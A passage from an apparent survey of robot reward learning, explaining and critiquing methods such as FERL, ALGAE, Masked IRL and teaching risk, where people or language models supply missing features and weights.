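One way to fill the gap, known as deep IRL, is to ask for more demonstrations and train a neural network to compute the reward directly from raw measurements, such as the positions of the robot's joints. The network can represent almost any feature, but so many functions of the raw measurements fit a handful of demonstrations that it often learns one that fails in other situations. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed asking the person for data about the missing feature alone in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. Their method, FERL, uses a neural network only to compute that feature.

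The person provides *feature traces*, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights, because identical traces add no new information.

The order of the states supplies the training data. Every state in a trace should have more of the feature than every later state, so a trace of 30 states gives 435 comparisons. If φ(s) is the network's value for state s, the model says that s has more of the feature than s′ with probability

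exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This is the same exponential choice formula, applied to a feature instead of a reward. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded orderings, and the formula tolerates a few places where the person's hand drifted the wrong way.

FERL also assumes that all traces start at the same high feature value and end at the same low one, because the orderings within a trace do not compare states from different traces. The algorithm pairs each starting state with every other starting state, does the same for the final states, and trains the network to predict that either state in a pair is equally likely to have the higher value. Ten traces of 30 states produce 4,350 orderings but only 90 of these pairs, so the researchers gave the pairs extra weight. A person can also mark a trace as starting or ending partway along the scale.

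Once the feature is trained, the algorithm adds it to the list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that led it to detect the missing feature. It estimates how that push would have bent the rest of the robot's path, then adjusts the new weight to favour the bent path over the original. The robot then plans a new path with the updated reward.

Traces cover states that good demonstrations leave out. Someone who wants to protect a laptop never demonstrates carrying coffee over it, so her demonstrations provide little evidence of how bad that would be, but her traces start there. A demonstration also reflects both what matters and how much it matters compared with everything else, while a trace shows only what matters.

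Even perfect traces leave the feature itself partly ambiguous. Closeness on a scale from 0 to 1 and the square of that closeness put the states in the same order, but they can lead to different choices when the robot has to trade distance from the laptop against height above the table. Fixing the starting and final values doesn't remove this ambiguity, because squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged. The network and its training determine the values in between, so experiments are needed to check whether those values are right.

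FERL can also get the weights wrong because it updates only the new feature's weight. Suppose an observer of the two rooms has given "in room B" a weight of 2, sees that this no longer predicts the woman's presses after the electrician's visit, and learns the feature "press b". If he keeps the old weight and fits only the new one to the latest presses, he gets 2 for the button. With these weights, she would have pressed b 95 per cent of the time under the original wiring, but she pressed it 73 per cent of the time. Fitting both weights to both records gives the correct values, 1 for the button and 0 for the room.

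### How well the learned features worked

An expert who knew the algorithm first taught the JACO arm six features, including height above the table, keeping the cup upright and distance from a person. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with the formula the expert had in mind, at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. Most of the learned features matched their formulas closely, including at values between the extremes. The table and laptop features needed only about four traces. The hardest feature penalised passing between two objects as well as over them, and the network learned only its general outline.

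When the network was given both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations and learned some features poorly, so the researchers trained it on only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right about 85 per cent of the time. A person therefore still had to decide which measurements could matter, but did not have to write a formula.

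They then tested whether the new feature improved the reward. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. They compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy IRL, which had the same known features and learned the rest from an expert's demonstrations. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. FERL improved steadily with more traces, while deep IRL did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. Across 100 pairs of starting points and goals, the paths planned with FERL's rewards also scored better under the true reward.

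In the user study, 12 people taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. They dragged the arm with a mouse because the pandemic prevented tests on the real robot. Their features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than features taught by experts, but a study this small could have missed a moderate difference. Several people complained about the mouse but said they knew what they wanted to show. Those who taught all three features better than average were also more confident, even before they saw the results.

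Rewards built with these users' features were still more accurate than those from deep IRL, even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the users did only part of the teaching.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) removed the known features and built the whole reward from scratch in the journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. They taught one, two or three features, each with up to ten traces, and then fitted all the weights together from one, two or three demonstrations. They gave deep IRL up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations instead. When an expert taught the features, FERL's rewards were more accurate overall than deep IRL's. Deep IRL produced equally good paths when the reward depended only on the table, but worse ones when it combined several features.

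FERL had no significant advantage over deep IRL when it used the features that the 12 users had taught. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the simulator partly explains the result, since distances in a three-dimensional scene are hard to judge on a flat screen, and deep IRL again had expert data from the real arm. Both points are fair, but a reward built from scratch depends entirely on what people teach, and errors in several features can add up. There is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary users can teach features well enough to repair a mostly correct list than to replace it.

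All 12 users had technical backgrounds and 11 were men, so they don't represent ordinary users well. The researchers also told them which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. Someone who has just pushed a robot away from her laptop probably knows what bothered her, but the study did not test whether she could turn that knowledge into traces. Some features would be hard to trace even for someone who knew what she wanted. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which is too abstract to act out, and strict limits, which switch on suddenly instead of fading with distance.

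### Questions about similarity and preference

A person who can't act out a feature may still recognise when two movements are alike in the ways that matter to her. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three movements and ask which two are most similar. Their method, *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning), uses the answers to learn several features at once without anyone naming them.

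Suppose a person watches a robot carry a cup quickly over a laptop, slowly over it, and slowly around it. If she says the first two movements are the most alike, the laptop matters more to her sense of similarity than speed does. A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and training brings the lists for movements she calls similar closer together and pushes the others apart. Those numbers then serve as features, and her answers to separate questions about which movements she prefers determine how much each feature counts.

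In simulation and in a user study, the resulting representations carried over to new settings better than those learned without human answers or from data about a single task, although the researchers call them far from perfect. The approach also has two drawbacks that FERL avoids. It is hard to tell what any one of the numbers means, so a person can't easily check whether something is still missing. She may also judge movements by differences she notices but doesn't care about, such as whether the arm bends left or right.

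Preference answers can also be used to learn both missing features and weights. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) kept a list of hand-written features for a simulated driving task and trained a neural network to add more, using only people's choices between pairs of trajectories. This requires no new kind of input from people, but it brings back the difficulty that FERL was designed to avoid. Each choice depends on both the features and their weights, so the method has to learn both from the same data.

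### Learning a concept only as far as the decision needs

FERL is meant to learn a feature accurately everywhere the robot can reach, but a single decision may depend on only a small part of that feature. *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (2009), by Craig Boutilier, Kevin Regan and Paolo Viappiani, addressed this more than a decade earlier for software that recommends products. It considers a user who judges products by a concept of her own that isn't in the catalogue. The software has the catalogue's attributes but not her rule for combining them, so it asks her yes/no questions about whether particular products fit the concept. It stops asking once it can make a good recommendation, even if her definition is still unclear.

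The regret of a recommendation is how much better off the user would have been with the best alternative. The software uses *minimax regret*, which means it picks the product whose worst-case regret is smallest. Suppose a user wants a safe car, and safety, whatever she means by it, is worth 5 points to her.

| Car | Value apart from safety | Does she consider it safe? | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
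| 1 | 10 | Unknown | 10 or 15 |
| 2 | 7 | Yes | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | Unknown | 3 or 8 |

If the software recommends the first car, it loses at most 2 points, which happens if she considers that car unsafe. If it recommends the second, it could lose 3. Asking whether the first car is safe reduces the regret to zero whatever she answers. The third car can never be the best choice, so asking about it is useful only if her answer also indicates whether the first is safe. If the first car had been worth 13 apart from safety, the software could have recommended it without asking.

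This example assumes that the software knows how much safety is worth to her. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (2010), Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani dropped that assumption and chose questions that reduce uncertainty about both the concept and its value.

Stopping early saves the user a lot of effort and suits someone buying one car from a fixed catalogue. It is riskier when the feature will be used again, because the unanswered questions may become important if a new car arrives or the robot moves to a different kitchen. FERL requires more effort from the user at the start, but the resulting feature can also help in later tasks.

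### Asking a language model what is missing

All of these methods need the person to answer questions or demonstrate a concept. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, asked a language model to guess the missing feature instead. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. Plan the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Give the language model this trajectory, the person's demonstration, and descriptions of the task and the surroundings, and ask for one feature not yet on the list that explains why the demonstration is better.
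3. Have the model write code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.
4. Fit all the weights again with maximum-entropy IRL, and stop if the new best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

The experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three tasks were in small mazes and four were on a simulated JACO arm, and each was missing one feature. The researchers compared ALGAE with two methods that use a language model without showing it any trajectories. In one, the model proposes all the features at once, and in the other it also sets the weights. They also compared ALGAE with a method that learned from the raw measurements. The table shows how well each method did when the goal had moved since the demonstration, from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best.

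| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights | Raw measurements | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (maze) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Lava (maze) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Water (maze) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table (arm) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
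| Angle of the cup (arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person (arm) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE beat the other methods on every feature, but in the last row it only tied with the method in which the language model also chose the weights. The averages come from three runs, so small differences mean little. ALGAE's advantage on most of the other tasks is large, however, and the researchers' explanation is plausible. Without a pair of trajectories to compare, the language model listed many irrelevant features, and the resulting rewards depended on them. Learning from raw measurements did no better than picking trajectories at random.

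The method also worked when two features were missing, which it added one at a time. On Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, ALGAE learned from three demonstrations per task and again outperformed rewards written entirely by the language model. The gap was wider than in simulation because the cluttered room gave the language model more irrelevant objects to include.

Peng and colleagues describe ALGAE as finding missing features without human input, but it starts from a person's demonstrations. In the simulated experiments, it also decided when to stop by comparing the two trajectories using the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a person could judge whether the behaviour is right. Without that person, the algorithm would have to decide whether a remaining difference comes from another missing feature or from an imperfect demonstration, the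 same problem that made a low β hard to interpret.

The language model also chooses between explanations by how plausible they sound. When a cup stays away from both a laptop and a person, the trajectories may not show which one mattered, and the model will name the more plausible one for the task. When people want ordinary things, this replaces many further demonstrations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model's prior matches what the person wants. Someone with an unusual reason for her behaviour may get a feature that fits all her demonstrations but misses her reason, and she would be better off teaching the feature herself.

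## Asking people which features matter

Sometimes a robot's feature list already contains everything a person cares about, and only the weight of each feature is uncertain. Suppose a woman shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and its distance from her laptop varies between runs. That distance is on the robot's list, but ordinary IRL gives it a weight near zero because her movements hardly depended on it. She may not mind having coffee near her laptop, or she may mind a lot but have been too busy watching the cup.

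### Attention and weight

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu give each feature its own level of attention. If φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along a trajectory τ and θᵢ is its weight, the probability of demonstrating τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person acts on feature i. The models in earlier sections use the same β for every feature.

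Attention and weight appear in this formula only as the product βᵢθᵢ, so demonstrations can reveal only the product. A weight of 2 with attention of 0.5 predicts the same movements as a weight of 1 with attention of 1. If the product is zero, either factor could be zero. Further demonstrations given in the same way make the estimate of the product more accurate but don't separate the two factors. This ambiguity is a milder case of not knowing how rational a person is. Attention can't be negative, so a nonzero product at least shows whether she likes or dislikes the feature.

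### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Suppose the cup's average distance from the laptop in five demonstrations is 10, 40, 15, 60 and 25 centimetres. The variance is about 412. Someone trying to keep the cup 40 centimetres away might produce 38, 41, 40, 42 and 39, with a variance of 2.5.

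Whether a variance is high depends on the feature and the room, so the robot needs something to compare it with. The researchers simulate many trajectories under different rewards, some that include the feature and some that ignore it. This gives two reference distributions for the variance, one for when people optimise the feature and one for when they don't.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to choose the most probable of all possible sets of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance for the laptop is six times as likely if she neglected it, while the variance for the cup's tilt is ten times as likely if she attended to it. If all sets are equally probable beforehand, the set containing only the laptop is six times as probable as the empty set and ten times as probable as the set containing both. The calculation assumes that the variances are independent, although the researchers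 acknowledge that features are often correlated.

The method is less suited to poor coverage, another problem that Merker and colleagues describe. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup might hardly vary. The demonstrations would provide little evidence of how much she cares about that distance, but the low variance would look like careful attention to it.

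### A question and some new demonstrations

Once the robot has chosen a set, it fills in a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations in which the person considers that feature.

The learner analyses the old and new demonstrations together, using the same weights but different levels of attention. It assumes low attention to the laptop and high attention to everything else in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. An error of 0.05 in the product of attention and weight becomes an error of 0.5 in the weight if the assumed attention is 0.1, but stays at 0.05 if the assumed attention is 1. The old demonstrations therefore have little influence on the laptop's weight.

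If the woman cares about the laptop, the new movements should consistently keep the cup away from it. If the distance still varies, the learner now attributes this to a low weight. The question can therefore separate indifference from inattention, but only if people attend to the feature the robot names and can act on it. Someone who tries to protect the laptop but finds the movement physically difficult will look indifferent, and a person who doesn't care may steer around it because the robot mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

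The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup. The four features were distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. They then used the true reward to score the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward rated highest.

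With one neglected feature, the method did better than choosing questions at random in all four cases and came close to a version that was given the right answer. With two, it still did better than random, by an amount that varied from pair to pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the score was high even before the robot asked anything, because trajectories that did well on the other three features could also do well on height. The simulated demonstrators followed the learner's model of attention, which made learning easier. But they also ignored every feature the robot didn't name, and real people might keep some attention on those features, which would give the robot more information.

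### What people did when the robot asked

In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. Before a demonstration, the robot either gave no guidance, carried out the movement it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. Each person did two tasks under each condition, with three demonstrations per task. The table shows the average change in the true reward, scaled so that the best and worst test trajectories differ by 1, and what people said they had emphasised in the 24 tasks under each condition.

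| What the robot did first | Change in reward | Only the neglected feature | That feature and others | Only others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Showed its current movement | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than either alternative, though the differences were only about 4 per cent of the full range. Watching the robot's mistakes was a poor substitute for having the feature named. After nine of the 24 tasks, people said they had worked only on other features.

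Most of the improvement came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. The figures in the table use the special attention levels only when the robot named the feature, because otherwise it didn't know what people had been told to attend to. When the researchers left the levels out, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the levels in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People's movements also varied more in the features the robot hadn't named, but with 12 participants, there isn't clear evidence that the new demonstrations were better in themselves.

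The researchers had told everyone that all four objectives mattered, and the robot always named the right one. This made the conditions comparable, but it also meant nobody was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop. So the study doesn't show whether asking the question can distinguish an indifferent person from a distracted one, which was the original problem.

Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce reported workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's movement first, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing the movement said it gave them something definite to correct.

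### Replacing demonstrations with choices

Asking for another demonstration puts the work back on someone who has already found the task hard to demonstrate. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. The robot still uses the original demonstrations, but it trusts them only where they seem reliable. It starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights and changes it for different groups of features:

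- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps the estimated weights and their uncertainty.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats all permitted weights as equally likely.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it centres the distribution tightly on zero.

The robot then chooses the question with the largest expected *information gain*, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. Suppose the laptop's weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and two trajectories differ by 3 in that feature and in nothing else. The robot has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If it knew the weight, it could predict the answer with 95 per cent confidence, leaving about 0.28 bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.72 bits. The gain would be zero if the trajectories differed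 only in the tilt of the cup and the robot already knew that weight. It would also be zero for two identical trajectories, because the person would choose between them at random whatever the weights were.

The robot can add an explanation asking the person to focus on the laptop. Without it, she might choose a trajectory because the cup was steadier, and the learner would have to infer how much each feature contributed to her choice. With the explanation, the learner assumes she ignores every other feature, so it attributes her choice entirely to the laptop.

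The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, with ten initial demonstrations and 20 different combinations of neglected features. The comparison method also chose questions by information gain, but it treated the demonstrations as reliable for every feature. On average, the new method's true reward was 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The headline figure of "up to 30.8%" is the largest gap for any combination. It occurred after four questions, when a robot carrying a sharp utensil had not learned to stay away from a person or to avoid pointing the utensil at them.

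These gains depend on finding the right features. If the robot wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, it discards a good estimate of that feature's weight and must relearn it. When one feature was neglected, the explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. A person who looks only at the laptop doesn't reveal how much extra tilt she would accept to protect it. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the explanation as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

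In the user study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions (the new starting distribution, explanations, both, or neither). Both changes significantly improved the reward, by similar amounts when used alone, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, with reported workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without them. People's overall rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, a trade-off that the explanations leave out.

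This is stronger evidence than the earlier study's that directing attention helps, but it covers only part of the process. The robot had the correct list of neglected features, a simulated person gave the initial demonstrations, and participants again knew which objectives mattered. The study shows that people can answer these questions well when the robot has the correct list, but not how often the robot would produce that list from real demonstrations.

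### Asking for reasons

A robot can also ask why someone prefers a trajectory. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to compare two simulated drives and then name the feature most responsible for their preference.

Suppose one drive is 2 units faster than another but passes 1 unit closer to other cars, and a woman prefers it. She may like speed, or she may be indifferent to speed and enjoy driving close to other cars. If she says speed was the main reason, and she makes no mistakes, her answer rules out the second explanation. Speed contributed more to her choice than closeness did, and she chose the faster drive, so the weight on speed must be positive. The algorithm allows for mistakes by assuming she is more likely to name a feature when its weight multiplied by the difference between the drives is larger.

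In a small pilot, people also compared drives more consistently when they had to give a reason. The estimated β for their comparisons was 5.65, compared with 1.6 when they didn't have to give one. This may be partly because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions that asked for a reason and 20 that didn't. They then saw drives based on the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and 74 per cent of the time they chose the drive based on the reward learned with reasons.

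People don't always know their reasons, and Basu and colleagues let them say so. In simulation, this raised the probability that the algorithm assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the researchers also made the question-selection algorithm account for the chance that people might skip a question, that probability fell to 0.23 for the same true weights. They suspect that their rule for choosing questions, which is designed to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible, worked badly with this more realistic model.

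The method needs features that people can understand and name. It also assumes that the reason people give is the one that influenced their choice. Someone who chose a drive because it felt smooth may name speed if smoothness isn't on the list.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people for more detail. A person chooses between two mushrooms, says which one has the better colour, size and so on, and describes which features mattered to her. The algorithm assumes that any feature she doesn't mention had no effect on her choice. If she chooses a small green mushroom over a large brown one and mentions only colour, the algorithm adds an invented comparison with the sizes swapped, in which she chooses a large green mushroom over a small brown one.

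When she leaves four of the six features unmentioned, a single answer can produce 15 extra comparisons, one for each combination of swaps. Together they push the weights of the unmentioned features towards zero. The algorithm swaps only the values of the two mushrooms she is comparing. This is a sensible precaution because, if both smelled the same, she would have no reason to mention smell even if she cared about it. Swapping equal values changes nothing, so her silence would not push the weight of smell towards zero.

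Asking people which features matter can also confuse attention with weight, because someone may leave out a feature that she forgot or found hard to describe. The user study couldn't test this properly because its 36 participants applied reward functions that the researchers had given them, so they knew which features counted. Under those conditions, the method learned more accurate rewards than plain comparisons did, especially when only a few features mattered, and participants didn't report significantly more effort. The method also assumes that people have separate preferences about features. Peng, Sun and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size as such.

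### Choosing between rewards and checking explanations

Software can also show a person possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up software to buy flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights for price and layovers until the software picks the right flight from the current list. Because she forgot about overnight flights, the software buys one the next time.

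Her finished reward shows only which flight she thinks is best on that list. The software can learn more by making her choose between two rewards that both give layovers a weight of zero. One would lead to buying a $6 flight and the other an $8 flight. She would want neither, but she chooses the reward that leads to the $8 flight, and the software infers that she dislikes flying overnight. Locking room B in the earlier example worked the same way, by showing how the woman ranked the rooms she would never normally choose.

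In another version, the software fixes most of the weights and lets her adjust one or a few, perhaps with sliders. Either kind of answer lowers the probability of rewards under which her chosen behaviour scores lower than the alternatives. The method assumes that she can judge the behaviour each reward would produce, which is easier with two options than with thousands.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated people, using 20 features and 20 questions per experiment. After as few as five questions, asking for the best reward in a small, randomly chosen set led to better behaviour in new environments than repeatedly asking for the best of all 10,000. Carefully chosen sets did better still. The experiments did not test whether real designers could answer accurately. The method also cannot find the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, because changing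 that weight has no effect on the behaviour Alice sees.

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have people check how much each feature contributes to a learned reward. In their example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so the car may have learned to stop only when a person is present. A human tester requests an explanation of the reward for a familiar scene, a person with two dogs. The explanation lists each feature's contribution, and a near-zero figure for dogs reveals the problem before the car encounters a dog without a person. The tester rejects the explanation and chooses the better of two alternatives, and the algorithm eliminates rewards that don't fit her answer.

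Mahmud and colleagues show that if a reward is a weighted sum of features, one perfect explanation from the tester would identify it. This is not much help, because the explanation is simply the list of weights. Asking the tester to choose between two explanations is more realistic. If the pairs are random, each choice eliminates half of the remaining possible rewards on average, so seven choices eliminate about 99 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues note that explanations may not be random in practice.

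The type of explanation matters too. Saliency maps show how strongly each feature affects the reward but not in which direction, so with five features they can leave 32 possible combinations of signs. In the simulated dog-walking task, the average reward was −2.01 with signed explanations, −4.19 with no explanations and −15.6 with saliency maps, compared with a best possible average of −2.00. A tester could approve a saliency map for a car that was rewarded for hitting dogs. Even with signs, the method requires someone who can recognise good reasoning about rewards, and Mahmud and colleagues report no study with human testers.

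### Instructions and relevance filters

Telling the robot what matters may be easier than answering any of these questions. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from my laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark each of the 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant or irrelevant. For this instruction, it should mark only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant.

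During training, the algorithm randomly changes each irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its output changes. This discourages rewards that depend on details such as where the person happened to be standing. The demonstrations still have to show how the relevant numbers affect the reward. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would make any mistake by the language model impossible to correct, so Hwang and colleagues use a penalty, which strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh.

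If the instruction is only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person wanted to avoid. If several answers fit, it returns all of them. Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. The method assumes that the instruction covers everything the person cares about and that the language model interprets it correctly.

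Both Merker papers also use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to filter out irrelevant features, because each extra feature doubles the number of possible neglected sets. Eight features give 256 sets, and 20 give over a million. Irrelevant features also tend to vary a lot, so the robot would keep asking about them without the filter.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the researchers ask the model what a typical person would consider necessary, and tell it to mark a feature as irrelevant if it isn't sure. They ask ten times about each feature and use the majority answer. The algorithm pulls the feature's weight towards zero in proportion to the size of the majority, so it pulls 60 per cent as hard when six answers out of ten agree as when all ten do.

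Suppose one of the objects on the table is a bowl that belonged to the woman's grandmother, and she doesn't want coffee anywhere near it. The language model will probably label the bowl irrelevant. In the earlier method, the robot never asks about it. The later method discards whatever her demonstrations showed about the bowl, even if she steered around it every time. Her answers to preference questions could eventually correct this, but the robot will rarely choose questions about a weight it already has a confident estimate of. If it also tells her to focus on the laptop, it assumes that the bowl had no influence on her answers. In the simulations, the true weight of every irrelevant object was zero, so they couldn't reveal this mistake.

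So it is only partly true that a human supplied the features. In the coffee task, researchers wrote a list of eight candidates, a language model cut it to four, and the user's demonstrations and answers determined their weights. The user has more influence when the language model works from her own words. In the flight-booking experiment by Peng, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 only had to identify which features people had mentioned. In Masked IRL, the language model has to infer what matters from an instruction that may be vague. The filter in the Merker papers receives only a description of the task, with no input from the user, so the language model has already chosen between indifference and inattention for every feature it removes.

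The robot could instead ask the user whether each feature matters, provided it does so before the filter removes the bowl. With eight candidates, that takes eight yes/no questions, which is probably less work for the user than giving a few demonstrations. With hundreds, something has to shorten the list first.

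## What happens when the supplied features are wrong

Suppose the observer of the woman who likes pressing b has only "in room B" on his list of features. He gives it a weight of 2, which fits her behaviour perfectly. Then a wire comes loose behind button b, so pressing either button in room A leaves her there. The inferred reward gives her nothing for pressing a button, and she can no longer reach room B, so the observer predicts that she will press each button half the time. But she still gets 1 point for every press of b, and she goes on pressing it 73 per cent of the time.

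A machine acting for her on the inferred reward would have no reason to prefer either button. If it tossed a coin at each step, it would collect 1 point out of a possible 2. If the electrician swapped the wires instead, the same reward would lead the machine to press button a every time to stay in room B, and she would get nothing.

The observer cannot tell from the original data that the features are wrong, and more data of the same kind only makes him more confident. His estimate of the weight is 2 ± 0.1 after 2,000 presses and 2 ± 0.01 after 200,000.

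### How much of the reward the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a bad list could cost. A teacher knows the full list of features and the true weights w\*, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner sees the features only through a matrix A, which might delete some of them or blend several into one. The *teaching risk* is

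ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Here v is a change in the features that makes no difference to what the learner sees, and the risk is the most that such a change can matter to the teacher. It equals the length of the part of w\* that lies in the hidden directions. Suppose a woman gets 0.6 for each press of b and 0.8 for each step she begins in room B. If the learner sees only the room, the risk is 0.6. For the woman who cares only about the button it is 1, the highest possible value. (Haug and colleagues use features of states only, but the definition works just as well for features of actions.)

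Suppose the learner now imitates the teacher by matching her discounted feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Judged by the true reward, the difference between their results is less than

ε/s(A) + ρ(A; w\*) × D

- ε is the mismatch between their totals, measured in the features the learner sees.
- s(A) is the smallest factor by which A shrinks a difference that the learner can see. If a sensor records a real difference of 1 as 0.1, a mismatch of 0.05 in its readings can be a real mismatch of 0.5.
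- D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, so it limits how far apart the hidden totals can be.

The proof splits the difference between the two sets of totals into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part has length at most ε/s(A), and because the weights have length 1, it adds at most ε/s(A) to the loss. The hidden part has length at most D, and each unit of it adds at most ρ, so it adds at most ρD. Better demonstrations reduce only the ε/s(A) term, and reducing the ρD term requires a better list of features.

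With the loose wire and a start in room A, the total for pressing b can be anything from 0 to 2, while the total for room B is always 0. D is 2, the risk is 1, and the bound is 2. A learner that always presses a matches the teacher's room total exactly and loses 2 points, so the bound is tight in this case. Under the original wiring, the bound is about 2.24, but the actual loss is zero because any learner that matches the room total must also press b as much as the teacher does.

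The risk is 1 under both wirings because it depends only on the weights and the list, not on how an environment can tie a hidden feature to a visible one. Calculating it also requires the true weights, so a teacher can do it but an observer trying to infer those weights cannot.

Haug and colleagues prove that if the risk is above zero and the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express. A perfect demonstrator should then look imperfect, which might help the observer. The smoothness assumption fails with finitely many states and actions, because the set then has flat faces and corners. A policy at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards. Always pressing b, for example, is optimal for both of the women in the two rooms.

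A bad feature list can make the best demonstration a poor one to learn from. In one example, five squares in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is on the middle square. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two squares. A learner that matches the teacher's total for visits to the middle square might do the same, or it might go to the left-hand end and alternate between the two worst squares. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle square and the one to its right, the worst the learner can do is alternate between the middle square and the one to its left. This demonstration earns the teacher less reward, but it protects the learner from a much larger loss.

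### Teaching the most useful feature first

As a remedy, Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher add features to the learner's list. She has a fixed set of features she can teach, and in each round she picks the one that lowers the risk most. The learner then retrains with the longer list. They stop when the learner's performance is close enough to hers or when she has taught a set number of features. Teaching a feature could mean installing a sensor in a car or telling a human pupil what to look out for. The set of teachable features has to be limited, because a teacher who could teach any feature would teach the reward itself and finish in one round.

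They tested the bound on simulated grids divided into blocks of four squares, with one feature for each block. On a grid with 100 blocks, they gave learners random views of between 1 and 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts. It was often high even when the risk was fairly large, so the bound is usually too pessimistic. Learners also coped better with a poor view when the discount factor was high, since a learner that gives more weight to later rewards needs to find only one good block, even a distant one.

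On a smaller grid with a few very good and very bad blocks, the teacher usually started with one of those blocks. In a third test, with 70 random features to choose from, choosing by risk did significantly better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than testing every remaining feature on a simulated copy of the learner, but that method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

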